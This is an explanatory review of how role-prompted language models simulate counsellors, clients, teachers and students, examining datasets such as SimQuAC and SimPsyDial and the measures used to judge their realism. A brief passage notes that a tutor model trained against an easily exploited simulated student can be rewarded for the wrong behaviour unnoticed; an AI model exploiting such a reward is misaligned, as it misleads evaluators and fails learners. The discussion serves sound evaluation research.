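# Simulated counselling and teaching dialogues from role-prompted language models, and how closely they match real conversations

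## What a role-prompted simulation is and how its realism is tested

A role-prompted simulation is a conversation in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, follows written instructions to play a person. In counselling research the model usually plays a counsellor or a client, and in education research it plays a teacher or a student. Researchers use these dialogues in place of human ones to train and test other AI systems and to give trainees practice. How well the dialogues can replace human ones depends on how closely they match what people would have said, and different ways of measuring that match can give conflicting results.

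Simulated learners are older than LLMs. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) traces them back to tutoring programs of the 1980s and 1990s, whose designers had to catalogue a learner's possible mistakes by hand. The paper also cites an earlier review of work from 2010 to 2019, which found that almost half of the studies offered no formal evidence that their simulated learners behaved like real ones. LLMs removed the need for most of the cataloguing, but simulations still need that evidence, and its absence is easier to overlook when the transcript is fluent.

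### Role prompts

An LLM is first trained to predict the next word in a text. Since its training text contains many people talking, it can continue a passage in the voice of almost any of them. Developers then train it further to speak as one character, a helpful assistant, which is what users talk to by default. A role prompt instructs the model to play a different character. It usually goes into the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the conversation begins. A typical template, from *Persistent Personas?* (2025), has a slot for the role's name and description, followed by instructions to speak from the character's perspective, stay in character and never admit to being an AI.

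A role prompt alters the model's internal activity while it writes, but it requires no further training and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The method therefore takes few resources and, as *AI YOU Town* (2026) notes, is easy to carry over from one model to another. Prompting is still the usual choice. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, here usually conversational turns written by real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a model that was fine-tuned on the human side of chatbot conversations and wrote more realistic messages than prompted models did.

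Suppose a researcher wants to simulate a counselling session about a failed exam. The client's prompt contains a role card, which describes the person. This card describes Dana, a 20-year-old nursing student who has failed an exam and told nobody, is slow to open up and distrusts advice. The counsellor's prompt specifies short replies, one question at a time and no early solutions. In an invented exchange, the client might begin, "hi, not sure this is worth your time." The counsellor answers, "I'm glad you wrote. What's been going on?" The client writes, "school i guess. i failed something and everyone thinks i passed," and the counsellor asks who would be hardest to tell. "My mum," the client replies. "She'd be nice about it, and that would make me feel worse."

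That would be a good simulation. In a worse one, Dana says in the third turn that she has been avoiding her feelings, thanks the counsellor and decides to phone home.

A model may have more trouble playing Dana than playing the counsellor. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed most in how far they lay from the default assistant. In one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, the tutor, teacher and consultant lay close to the assistant, while the fool and the procrastinator were among the furthest from it. The experiment did not involve counselling or lessons, so it is only suggestive, but a student who has not done the reading is much further from a chat model's usual character than a teacher is. Models also slip out of their roles. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right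 Destination, Wrong Journey*, found that their simulated client sometimes began to talk like a counsellor after several turns.

### Two ways of producing a dialogue

In a two-agent simulation, two separately prompted models, which may be copies of the same model, take turns, each playing one speaker. A program sends the first model its role prompt and the transcript so far, adds the reply to the transcript, and does the same with the second model, repeating this until a rule ends the conversation. In the version that Gong and colleagues used, the client model receives a description of the client's problem at every turn. The counsellor model receives only the conversation, so it has to ask questions to find out what is wrong. Neither model receives the other's instructions. The two models often failed to find a stopping point and continued until the program cut them off.

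In single-pass generation, one model writes both sides of the conversation in one output. The single-pass prompt in the same study specifies 60 to 80 messages about one emotional problem and sets the course of the conversation in advance, with exploration up to message 60 and a gradual close after that. The model therefore already has the client's problem, and instructions about when to wind down, when it writes the counsellor's questions. It can write a fitting question without having to work it out from the client's replies.

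*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simulating a conversation, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. In one, a single model wrote the whole scene with full knowledge of both characters. In the other, two models played one character each and had only that character's information. The characters had private goals and secrets and met in everyday situations, such as haggling over a second-hand chair. GPT-4 scored how well they reached their goals, and the scores were significantly higher when a single model wrote the scene. Human judges also found those dialogues more natural, probably in part because the separate agents were long-winded, and asking them to be brief did not easily fix this.

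In the bargaining scenes, the buyer and seller always reached a deal when one model wrote both sides. Two separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely, as people do. The single-writer method was therefore less realistic on this point, even though it scored higher for sounding human. Both models are long superseded, and newer ones may be less wordy, but the difference in what each speaker knows comes from the set-up and would remain with any model.

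Papers use the label "zero-shot" in two senses, which causes confusion. In *Let the LLMs Talk*, Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas (2023) use it to mean that the prompts contain instructions but no example dialogues, and their simulation has two agents. Gong and colleagues use it for single-pass generation, in contrast to "dual agent", but in the same paper they describe somebody else's two-agent system as "zero-shot prompted". Both single-pass and two-agent simulations can be run with or without examples, so it is clearer to keep "zero-shot" for work from instructions alone, without examples or extra training for the task.

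### Why researchers substitute simulated dialogues

Real counselling transcripts are among the most private kinds of text, and few people can consent to their release without some risk. Producing them also requires professionals, who are scarce. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) cites a World Health Organization figure of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people for the median country. Actors who play clients for trainees avoid the privacy problem, but they are expensive to hire and train. By comparison, the simulators that Sabour and colleagues ran on GPT-4o cost 5 to 15 US cents for a session of up to 15 turns.

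Developers use such dialogues to train counselling and tutoring models, either by fine-tuning a model on simulated conversations or by letting it practise with a simulated student and rewarding it for the student's progress. They can also test how a support chatbot responds to a simulated client in crisis without exposing a real person in crisis to a bad answer. Trainees can practise by talking to a simulated client or student themselves, and teachers can try out a lesson before giving it to a class.

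These uses are vulnerable to different errors. A trainee who has only met simulated clients may expect real clients to open up when asked. A chatbot tested on agreeable clients will score too highly. Training a model is perhaps the most vulnerable use, because optimisation reinforces whatever behaviour the simulator rewards. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that if a simulated student is easy to exploit, the tutor is rewarded for the wrong behaviour and nobody notices.

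### Fidelity and quality

Fidelity is how closely simulated dialogues match human ones on a stated measure. Quality is how good they are by some standard of counselling, teaching or writing. People often treat high quality as evidence of high fidelity, but it can be evidence of low fidelity. Human clients ramble, change the subject, and may well leave no better than they came. Leaving these things out of a dialogue will please most raters, but it also makes the dialogue less like a human one.

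In *Interactive Agents* (Qiu and Lan, 2024), an early two-agent study, simulated counselling sessions were rated higher than real ones on working alliance, which is the counsellor and client's agreement on goals and tasks and the bond between them. In another, by Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas, the simulated teacher gave longer answers than the human teachers, and its answers tended to be more accurate and complete. These differences are improvements in quality, but they also make the simulations less faithful to real conversations.

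*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 human participants on the same set of tasks for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another, which made the tasks easier than they were with people. Models with greater general ability did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully.

How realistic a simulation needs to be depends on who is being simulated and for what purpose. Someone building a training set may reasonably want simulated counsellors who are better than average, but it is much harder to think of a reason to want simulated clients who recover faster than real ones.

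### Levels and kinds of evidence

Researchers can test realism in a single turn, a whole dialogue or a population of speakers. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, do all three for simulated clients with depression. They count the words in each message, track how emotion changes over the conversation, and check whether the clients differ from one another as much as human speakers do. Realism at one level does not guarantee it at the next. A client whose messages are all plausible may still move from despair to gratitude in ten minutes, and a thousand plausible conversations may all tell the same story. Averages can also mislead. If half of a group of real clients improve a lot and the rest not at all, a simulator whose clients all improve moderately will match the average but none of the individual clients.

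Gong and colleagues use the term process fidelity for the requirement that a simulated dialogue resemble a human one in its course as well as its ending. For example, a simulated client can reach relief gradually, through the counsellor's replies, or abruptly, because the prompt specified when it should happen.

Researchers test the realism of simulated dialogues in several ways. The most direct is to take the same measurements on the simulated dialogues and on a reference corpus of human conversations. Experts can also read the dialogues or take part in them. In one such study, which *StudentSim* (2026) summarises, instructors found simulated students overly attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. LLM judges, which are language models that rate or label dialogues in place of people, are far cheaper than experts, but their ratings sometimes contradict the experts'.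 Finally, researchers can measure how a simulation affects the results of later work that uses it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the AI agent under test the same and changed only the model that played its user. The agent's measured success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in the user's role.

These tests may miss the flaws they are meant to catch. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked this by deliberately damaging simulated users of AI agents that build things such as web apps. It damaged them in ten ways, such as swapping a user's goal for another or having the user approve broken work, and looked at whether the scores from four published evaluation methods fell. The best two methods detected six of the ten kinds of damage, and the worst detected none. Some overall scores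 rose for users instructed to accept broken work. The paper's own set of measures detected all ten, which is a little less impressive because it was designed with these failures in mind. Of the six simulators scored with these measures, none came first on all three of usefulness for ranking agents, resemblance to the user population and faithfulness to individual users.

### How real the human side is

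Reference corpora vary in how real their conversations are. The most realistic contain recorded sessions between professional counsellors and their clients, such as the 550 text-based conversations that Qiu and Lan used for comparison. Because such recordings are hard to obtain and harder to share, many studies use other sources. ESConv, a widely used public collection, holds 1,300 peer-support chats in which the supporters were crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) with some training. AnnoMI consists of 133 counselling sessions from educational and training videos, all performed as demonstrations, including 23 of poor practice. Other public videos may show real or staged therapy, and it is not always easy to tell which. In education, the human "teacher" and "student" may be two crowd workers discussing a Wikipedia article.

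Some dialogues are hybrids of real and simulated conversation. PsyDial keeps edited versions of real counsellors' turns, but GPT-4o rewrote everything their clients said. Medical schools have long used actors as patients, and *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) argues that their dialogue is a realistic stand-in, though not a perfect gold standard.

How realistic a simulation appears can depend on the corpus it is compared with. Supporters talk about their own lives in about 12 per cent of their turns in ESConv, but in only about 1 per cent in AnnoMI, because professional norms discourage it. A simulated counsellor who never does so would look unrealistic compared with ESConv but nearly normal compared with AnnoMI. Gong and colleagues, who use both corpora, attribute part of the difference to the supporter's role.

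### Three statistics

Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose the same label, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 turns and would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. A test of statistical significance can't show this, because even a trivial difference is significant in a big enough sample. The usual effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual values. If human clients average 20 words a turn and simulated clients average 28, both with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.8, which is large by convention.

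Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, such as the shares of negative and other turns in two sets of dialogues. It averages how far each distribution is from the midpoint between them. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 50% of the human clients' turns and 90% of the simulated clients' turns are negative, the divergence is about 0.15.

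## Two GPT-4 models as teacher and student: SimQuAC

SimQuAC is a collection of 334 simulated question-and-answer conversations from December 2023. Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 play a student who asks about a Wikipedia article, and another play a teacher who answers from the text. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are mostly of historical interest, but the design is still relevant. Qiu and Lan cite the paper as a motivation for their simulated counselling sessions and use a nearly identical check on the model's replies. SimQuAC is also a convenient first case because it copies a human dataset, QuAC, which can serve as the reference corpus.

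### The human original

Choi, He and colleagues (2018) built *QuAC* (Question Answering in Context) by pairing crowd workers to discuss one section of a Wikipedia article, usually about a person. The worker playing the student saw the section's heading and the article's opening paragraph, but not the section itself, and asked questions to learn as much about it as possible. The worker playing the teacher could read the section. For each question, the teacher had to select a single continuous stretch of the text (a span) of at most 30 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or else mark the question as unanswerable. The teacher could also signal yes or no, and whether the subject was worth a follow-up question. The dataset has 13,594 dialogues and 98,407 questions.

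These rules produce some odd conversation. When one student asks about the origin of Daffy Duck, the teacher replies only "first appeared in Porky's Duck Hunt". The information is fine, but people don't usually talk that way. A teacher also couldn't combine facts from two paragraphs, even when the question called for it.

Choi and colleagues paid the workers by the turn, at a rate that rose as the dialogue went on and averaged 33 US cents per question. A dialogue ended after twelve answered questions, after a third unanswerable one, or when either worker chose to stop. Teachers therefore had a financial reason to give even a loosely related answer instead of "no answer". The dialogues averaged about seven questions, of which a fifth were unanswerable.

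### The simulation loop

In SimQuAC, the GPT-4 student is prompted to ask questions about a topic without seeing the section that contains the answers. The GPT-4 teacher is given the section and prompted to answer by copying from it, or to reply that it cannot find the answer. It can give several spans of up to 40 tokens, whereas QuAC's human teachers could give only one of up to 30. The human teachers also gave signals about follow-up questions, but Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas describe no equivalent in SimQuAC.

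The two models take turns, and a program checks each message before adding it to the transcript. It rejects messages that are too long or contain line breaks or numbered lists, which are signs that the model is writing a document instead of conversing. It also rejects teacher answers that don't come from the section. When a message fails, the program prompts the model for a better one, and a "patience" setting of 4 limits the retries. The conversation ends after a set number of questions.

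This validation and regeneration requires few resources and no extra training. Because the finished transcripts show GPT-4's behaviour after filtering, readers can't tell from them how often the model broke the rules. Anyone who reuses the prompts without the checks should expect worse conversations.

The stopping rule matters even more for the comparison with people. SimQuAC contains 4,005 questions in 334 dialogues, an average of 11.99, so nearly every conversation must have continued until the program stopped it at a limit of 12. The human dialogues averaged 7.3 questions because people stopped when they were no longer getting answers or lost interest.

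### The simulated teacher

Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas tested the teacher separately from the student by having GPT-4 answer the 359 questions that human students had asked in 50 QuAC conversations. At least three raters compared GPT-4's answers with the human teacher's for each conversation. They preferred the simulated teacher in 87.7% of conversations and the human one in 6.1%.

The raters also judged the answers on correctness, completeness and naturalness. Some of GPT-4's advantage in accuracy and completeness comes from the rules, which let it join three spans while the human teachers had to choose one. Joining spans usually makes an answer more complete, and probably more natural too, since the human answers were often broken fragments. The comparison would have been fairer if both had worked under the same limit.

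Even with equal limits, preference would be a poor measure of fidelity. If the simulated teacher imitated the human teachers perfectly, raters would prefer each about equally often. The 88 to 6 result shows that the two kinds of answer were easy to tell apart.

Decisions about whether a question had an answer are a better measure of how closely the model matched the human teachers. Both found no answer in the text for 41 of the 359 questions. Only the model found none for another 54, and only the human for another 18. The model therefore left 95 questions unanswered (26%), and the human teachers 59 (16%). Cohen's kappa for these counts is about 0.41, so the two agreed well above chance but were far from interchangeable.

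It isn't clear who was right about the 54. GPT-4 may have missed answers that were there. But the human teachers were also paid to keep the conversation going, and Choi and colleagues show one of them offering loosely related facts to help a struggling student. A model that doesn't do this may be more accurate but less like a human teacher.

The model and the human gave identical answers to 77 questions, including 41 where both replied "cannot find". Of the 246 questions that both answered, 36 received identical answers, or about one in seven. Exact identity is a strict standard, since many QuAC questions have several good answers and two people would often choose different spans.

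### The simulated student

The simulated student asked more and longer questions than the human students did. Its conversations also revealed more of the hidden section. Coverage, the share of the section's text that appears in the answers, was 0.365 in SimQuAC and 0.238 in QuAC. Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas conclude that the simulated student asks more diverse questions and explores more aspects of a topic.

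Much of this advantage could come from the set-up, since twelve questions will usually uncover more text than seven. Dividing coverage by the number of questions gives about 3.0% of the section per question for the simulated student and 3.3% for the human one, so the advantage disappears. This measure slightly disadvantages the longer conversations, because later questions have less new text left to find. Coverage also depends on the teacher, whose longer answers reveal more text whatever the student asks. A cleaner test would cut both sets of conversations to the same length and have the same teacher answer all the questions.

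The simulated student was also worse at asking questions answerable from the section. About 37% of its questions went unanswered, against 17% for the human students. The teacher model accounts for some of the gap, since it left 26% of questions unanswered even when people asked them. The rise from 26% to 37% presumably comes from the simulated student's questions or from the length of its conversations, since Choi and colleagues found that questions become more likely to be unanswerable as a dialogue goes on. A typical twelve-question conversation contains four or five unanswered questions, whereas QuAC's rules would have ended it at the third.

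Another way to compare students is by the order of their questions. Human students in QuAC couldn't see the section, but they tended to ask first about material near its start and last about material near its end. Biographical sections mostly run in chronological order, and people usually ask about a life in that order too. Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order in which a student asked the questions with the order in which the answers appear in the text.

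Suppose a section describes a singer's debut, then a second album, then retirement, and a student asks about the debut, the retirement and the second album, in that order. Three questions make three pairs. The debut comes before the retirement in both the conversation and the text, and before the second album in both, so those two pairs agree. The retirement and the second album are the wrong way round, so that pair disagrees. The correlation is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing ones, divided by the total number of pairs:

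(2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

A student who asked questions in the exact order of the text would score 1, and one who went through it backwards would score −1. A simulated student should match the human score rather than get the highest one, since a score near 1 would suggest that the student was working through the text section by section. The measure excludes unanswered questions, which have no position in the text and make up more than a third of SimQuAC.

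Later studies suggest that simulated students are also wordy with other models and in other tasks. In *TeachLM* (2025), a student model without fine-tuning averaged 66 words per turn when talking to a GPT-4 tutor, while human students averaged 23 with human tutors and 26 with GPT-4. The model also asked more questions, 1.9 per turn compared with 1.1 for students with human tutors. Fine-tuning on real students' turns made the model talk more like people do with an AI tutor.

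More capable models still have this problem. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) prompted six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, to play people using a chatbot, each with a task made up of several pieces of information to convey. The models conveyed 77 to 86% of the pieces on average, but used a median of 77 to 190 words for each, compared with 34 for real users. They also tended to say too much at once. Two models revealed 70 to 77% of the task in their first message, compared with 56% for real users.

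Gul and colleagues then ran the messages through three programs trained to distinguish human from AI text, and passed a conversation if at least one program classified it as human. Even by this lenient standard, the best of the six models, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed only 10.2% of the time. The models played chatbot users rather than students, and the study's coverage measure is the share of a task conveyed, not of a text revealed. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of realism.

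### Whether SimQuAC is easier for reading programs

Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas also tested five reading-comprehension models, which pick out the part of a text that answers a question, on both datasets. On SimQuAC, precision is higher for all five models, but exact match is lower for all five, and F1 changes by only about one point. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that the models do better on SimQuAC. If they did do better, the simulated conversations might be cleaner or more predictable than the human ones.

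Precision is the share of the program's chosen words that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the program chose. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. Exact match counts only answers that match the reference word for word.

The longer answers in SimQuAC could produce this pattern without the questions being any easier, because a longer answer tends to raise precision and lower recall. For example, a program might always select ten words. If a human teacher's answer has 12 words and six of them are among the ten, precision is 60%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 55%. If the simulated teacher's answer has 20 words and eight of them are among the ten, precision rises to 80%, but recall drops to 40% and F1 is about 53%. A perfect match also becomes less likely as answers get longer.

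The drop in exact match shouldn't count for much either. Choi and colleagues rejected the measure for QuAC because it is often unclear where an answer should begin or end. F1 is the better guide, and on QuAC it ranges from about 16 for a randomly chosen sentence to about 81 for people, so a one-point difference is small. The two datasets therefore seem about equally hard for these programs. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use SimQuAC as test material, but it is almost no evidence that the conversations are alike.

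### Answering from a text and teaching

The "teacher" in both datasets does very little teaching. It never asks a question, checks what the student has understood or decides what should come next. *Book2Dial* (Macina, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes QuAC as a non-educational dataset. It groups this kind of question-answering with direct instruction, the part of teaching that passes on facts, and separates it from Socratic questioning and from scaffolding, in which a teacher gives a learner just enough help to take the next step.

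In their own experiment, which was closer to a classroom, two GPT-3.5 models discussed sections of school textbooks. The teacher model was given the full text, while the student model was given only information such as titles, summaries and key terms. The resulting dialogues scored better on most quality criteria than those from two other automatic methods. Even with textbooks as source material, they lacked the natural scaffolding of educational conversation, and they contained invented facts and repetition.

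The student's role is just as unusual, because the student asks every question in QuAC and SimQuAC, while students in real classrooms seldom ask any. *Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) found that students asked questions about 240 times as often in one-to-one tutoring as in classrooms. SimQuAC's student is therefore closer to a tutored student than to a member of a class, and closer still to somebody using a search engine. GPT-4 had also very probably been trained on these Wikipedia articles, so the simulated student was partly pretending not to know the material. Nobody tested whether the students in either dataset knew more at the end. Evidence about simulated teaching has to come from comparisons with real lessons, such as later work on recorded mathematics classes.

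## Two GPT-4 models as counsellor and client: SimPsyDial

SimPsyDial is a collection of 1,000 simulated counselling sessions in Chinese, in which one copy of GPT-4 plays the client and another plays the counsellor. Qiu and Lan introduced it in *Interactive Agents*, which they posted in August 2024 and revised in May 2026. Unlike SimQuAC, which copies an artificial task, SimPsyDial has a reference corpus of real sessions. This corpus, RealPsyDial, contains 550 text chats between clients and professional counsellors, from an online platform where a session lasts about an hour.

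Earlier Chinese datasets often came from a single model that turned a written request for help into a conversation. Qiu and Lan used separate models for the counsellor and the client so that the counsellor wouldn't know the client's problem in advance.

### The prompts and the loop

Each simulated client is based on a real request for help from *PsyQA* (2021), a dataset of questions that people posted anonymously and publicly on the Chinese mental health site Yixinli. Qiu and Lan kept only posts of more than 300 Chinese characters. Their later paper, *PsyDial* (2025), reports that the average PsyQA question is about 190 characters long, so the simulated clients are based on people who wrote about their problems at unusual length.

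The two versions of *Interactive Agents* differ on what the client model received. The revised paper describes 1,000 role cards with nine elements each, based on the posts. In the 2024 version, there are no cards and the model gets the post itself. Yet both versions report identical results, down to the 12,948 client messages, which suggests that Qiu and Lan did not run the simulation again with new prompts. Gong and colleagues, who analysed the public dataset, also describe its clients as built from whole posts.

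The published figures therefore probably describe clients that received a raw post. A model can borrow the writer's own phrases from a post, whereas a card would mostly give it facts to put into words. The results can't show which works better. Below, "profile" means whichever text described the client.

The rest of the client's prompt contains instructions to speak one or two sentences at a time, to disclose information gradually, and not to thank the counsellor or say goodbye early. It contains no instructions to show resistance, such as dodging a question or doubting a suggestion.

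The counsellor's prompt describes an experienced counsellor called Xiao Tian, who works in three stages. The exploration stage draws on client-centred therapy to help the client talk about the problem. The insight stage uses psychodynamic ideas to look for the problem's underlying causes, and the action stage uses cognitive behavioural therapy to change how the client thinks and acts. The prompt also allows only one question at a time and tells the counsellor to hold back empathy and affirmation early on. Near the end, the counsellor has to ask the client to summarise what has improved, which assumes that the client has made progress.

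Every session opens with the client saying "Hello". As in SimQuAC, a program rejects lists and overlong replies. The limit here is 200 Chinese characters per counsellor message. The session ends when the counsellor uses one of ten farewell phrases, which the paper calls an end token, or after 50 turns, each made up of a client message and the counsellor's reply.

Qiu and Lan used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 for both roles. They also tried GPT-3.5, GLM-4, DeepSeek-V2-Chat and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, but found that these models either wrote too much or ended the conversation too soon. GPT-4 was the most human-like of the five, though its sessions still differ a lot from real ones in how much the speakers write and how soon the conversation ends.

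### Shorter sessions and a more talkative counsellor

The last three rows of this table follow from the published message counts and average lengths.

| | Real sessions | Simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | 40 | 13 |
| Characters per client message | 34.5 | 54.1 |
| Characters per counsellor message | 26.1 | 70.8 |
| Client's characters per session | about 1,400 | about 700 |
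| Counsellor's characters per session | about 1,060 | about 920 |
| Client's share of the text | 57% | 43% |

The simulated counsellor writes almost as much in 13 turns as a real one does in 40, but the simulated client writes only half as much as a real client. As a result, simulated clients write less than their counsellors, whereas real clients write more.

Qiu and Lan acknowledge this problem, noting that real counsellors often speak less than their clients and gradually uncover deeper feelings. They list limited depth as a weakness of simulated counsellors. A year later, in *PsyDial*, they criticised existing datasets for having too few turns and the wrong balance of message lengths, both of which are faults in SimPsyDial.

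The average session ended long before the 50-turn limit, so the limit can't explain why sessions were short. The counsellor model usually ended the session by saying goodbye, whereas in SimQuAC the program ended nearly every conversation. GPT-4 had three stages to get through and no set time to fill, so it had more reason to move quickly from exploration to action than a human counsellor with an hour-long session.

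Dialogues in other synthetic datasets are short too. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compared four of these datasets, not including SimPsyDial, and found averages of about 6 to 18 turns per dialogue, compared with 36 to 38 in three collections with human counsellors. In the two collections where people also played the client, clients often gave simple answers or brief acknowledgements. Most of the synthetic clients did this less and gave detailed descriptions more often, which would also fit the long client messages in SimPsyDial.

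Asking a model to lengthen a counselling session doesn't reliably improve it. Qi and Inaba had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite expand 200 dialogues from the synthetic dataset with the longest conversations, and two LLM judges scored their quality out of 5. Direct expansion lowered the average score from 3.24 to 2.53. When the model also received a planned sequence of dialogue acts, from a planner trained on role-play between human counsellors, the average rose to 4.18. These scores don't measure how closely the dialogues match real sessions.

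### Whether the client follows its profile

Qiu and Lan tested the client in two ways, both of which compare its messages with its profile. The first is vocabulary overlap, the share of the profile's distinct words that the client uses at some point in the session:

overlap = (distinct words in both the profile and the client's messages) / (distinct words in the profile)

Suppose a client's whole profile is "I failed my nursing exam and have told nobody yet", which has ten distinct words, and the client's only message is "I failed an exam and my mum thinks I passed". Five of the profile's words appear in the message ("I", "failed", "exam", "and", "my"), so the overlap is 5/10, or 0.5. A client with a different profile writes "I think my husband and I are drifting apart". This message has nothing to do with the exam, but its overlap with the first profile is still 0.3 because it contains "I",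 "my" and "and".

Common words produce some overlap between any two texts, so the score needs a baseline. Qiu and Lan compared each client's messages with the client's own profile and with a randomly chosen one. The average score was 0.406 (SD 0.083) for matched pairs and 0.284 (SD 0.060) for random pairs. The effect size is about 1.7, which is very large.

The second test compares meaning rather than words. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, here 1,024 of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge:

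cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the lists treated as vectors. The matched pairs averaged 0.791 and the random pairs 0.570, an effect size of nearly 4.

These results show that the client model talked about the problem it was given. A simulated client has to do that to be useful, but it can do so without being realistic. A client that recited its whole profile in the first message would get a perfect overlap score, but it would be a poor imitation of a person who is slow to open up. The tests are also poor at detecting contradictions, because statements like "My mum knows" and "my mum doesn't know" have nearly the same vocabulary and are quite close in topic.

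More importantly, neither test involves a human client. Both measure how closely a simulated client follows its profile, which it can do without resembling a real client. Nobody knows how much a real person's words in a session would overlap with a post they had written beforehand. People leave things out, change their account of the problem, or turn out to have come about something else. If real clients scored 0.3, the simulated clients' 0.406 would suggest that they stick too closely to their profiles.

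### The range of problems

Qiu and Lan compared how varied the problems of simulated and real clients were. They had Qwen1.5-110B-Chat assign each client's complaint to one of 60 topics, and repeated the labelling three times. For each round they calculated the entropy of the topics, which measures how evenly the sessions are spread across them. Entropy is 0 if every session has the same topic, and about 5.9 bits if the sessions are spread evenly over all 60.

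The average entropy was 4.875 for the real sessions, equivalent to about 29 equally common topics, and 4.526 for the simulated ones, equivalent to about 23. Qiu and Lan report a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and conclude that the simulated clients are about as diverse as real ones.

The reported means and spreads don't support that p-value. Over three rounds, the standard deviation was 0.020 for the real sessions and 0.009 for the simulated ones. The standard error of the difference is therefore:

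√(0.020² / 3 + 0.009² / 3) ≈ 0.0127

The means differ by 0.349, or about 28 standard errors. Even with only three rounds, a t-test on these figures gives a p-value well below 0.001. The 2024 version calls 0.055 an "average" p-value, so it may come from several tests of something else, perhaps the frequencies of individual topics. It is not evidence that the two entropies are the same, and a p-value slightly above 0.05 wouldn't be good evidence of that even from a test comparing them.

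The t-test isn't ideal either, because the three rounds label the same dialogues and so capture only the labeller's inconsistency. A better test would resample the sessions and measure how much the entropy varies. With 550 sessions in one set and 1,000 in the other, a gap of this size would probably remain.

The simulated set is therefore somewhat less varied in topic than the real one. But we can learn little about GPT-4 from this, because the clients' problems came from people who posted on Yixinli. A model could give every client the same manner and the same emotional progression without lowering the entropy of their topics.

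### Working-alliance scores

The counsellors are compared using a working-alliance questionnaire for outside observers, who read a session and give scores from 1 to 7. The questionnaire has separate scales for goals, tasks and bond.

The scores, averaged over three rounds, almost certainly come from an LLM judge, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. The abstract of the revised paper attributes them to professional counsellors, but the method section names that model as the rater. The 2024 version has the same scores, also attributes them to the model, and prints the prompt.

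| Scale | Real sessions: mean (standard deviation) | Simulated sessions: mean (standard deviation) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.505 (0.744) | 6.045 (0.265) | 0.97 |
| Task | 5.695 (0.690) | 6.191 (0.417) | 0.87 |
| Bond | 5.807 (0.507) | 5.953 (0.190) | 0.38 |

The simulated sessions scored higher on all three scales, with large differences on goal and task and a fairly small difference on bond. Qiu and Lan interpret the higher means as better performance and the smaller spreads as better consistency. That is a reasonable way to describe training data, if one trusts the judge, but both differences are evidence against the simulation's realism.

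The difference in spread is perhaps the more serious problem. Scores on the goal scale vary nearly three times as much in the real sessions as in the simulated ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true of a scale that stops at 7, about a quarter of the real sessions would score below 5, and almost none of the simulated ones would. Some real clients and counsellors never agree on what they are trying to do, and SimPsyDial rarely shows this.

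The prompts probably explain part of this. A client with no instruction to resist tends to go along with whatever the counsellor proposes, and a counsellor who asks for a summary of improvements prompts the kind of statement that alliance raters look for. Gong and colleagues later found that 84.2% of SimPsyDial's sessions end with the client in a positive mood, compared with 67.3% of human peer-support chats in ESConv.

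Qiu and Lan acknowledge the missing resistance as a limitation and plan to add it. They suspect it arises because developers train chat models to follow instructions and please human raters. They think a client played by such a model may ignore pressures that make real clients more resistant, such as family, work and even suicide risk.

Some of the gap may also come from the judge, since Qwen may give higher scores to the fuller and tidier replies that another language model writes. To separate this effect from a real difference in alliance, counsellors would need to rate a sample of both sets without knowing which set each dialogue came from.

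### A counselling model trained on the simulations

Qiu and Lan created SimPsyDial mainly to train a counselling model without private transcripts. They fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and deepseek-llm-7b-chat, to produce the simulated counsellor's next reply from the conversation so far. They called the result SimPsyBot and compared it with four existing Chinese counselling models, three trained on dialogues that language models had written from posts or case reports and one, PsyChat, trained on the real sessions in RealPsyDial.

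In the 2024 version, five professional counsellors judged 200 dialogues. In each, GPT-4 played a client based on one of 100 posts that Qiu and Lan had kept out of the training data. At each turn the counsellor saw three replies, one from SimPsyBot and two from other models, in random order and without names. The reply the counsellor picked became part of the conversation, and the client responded to it.

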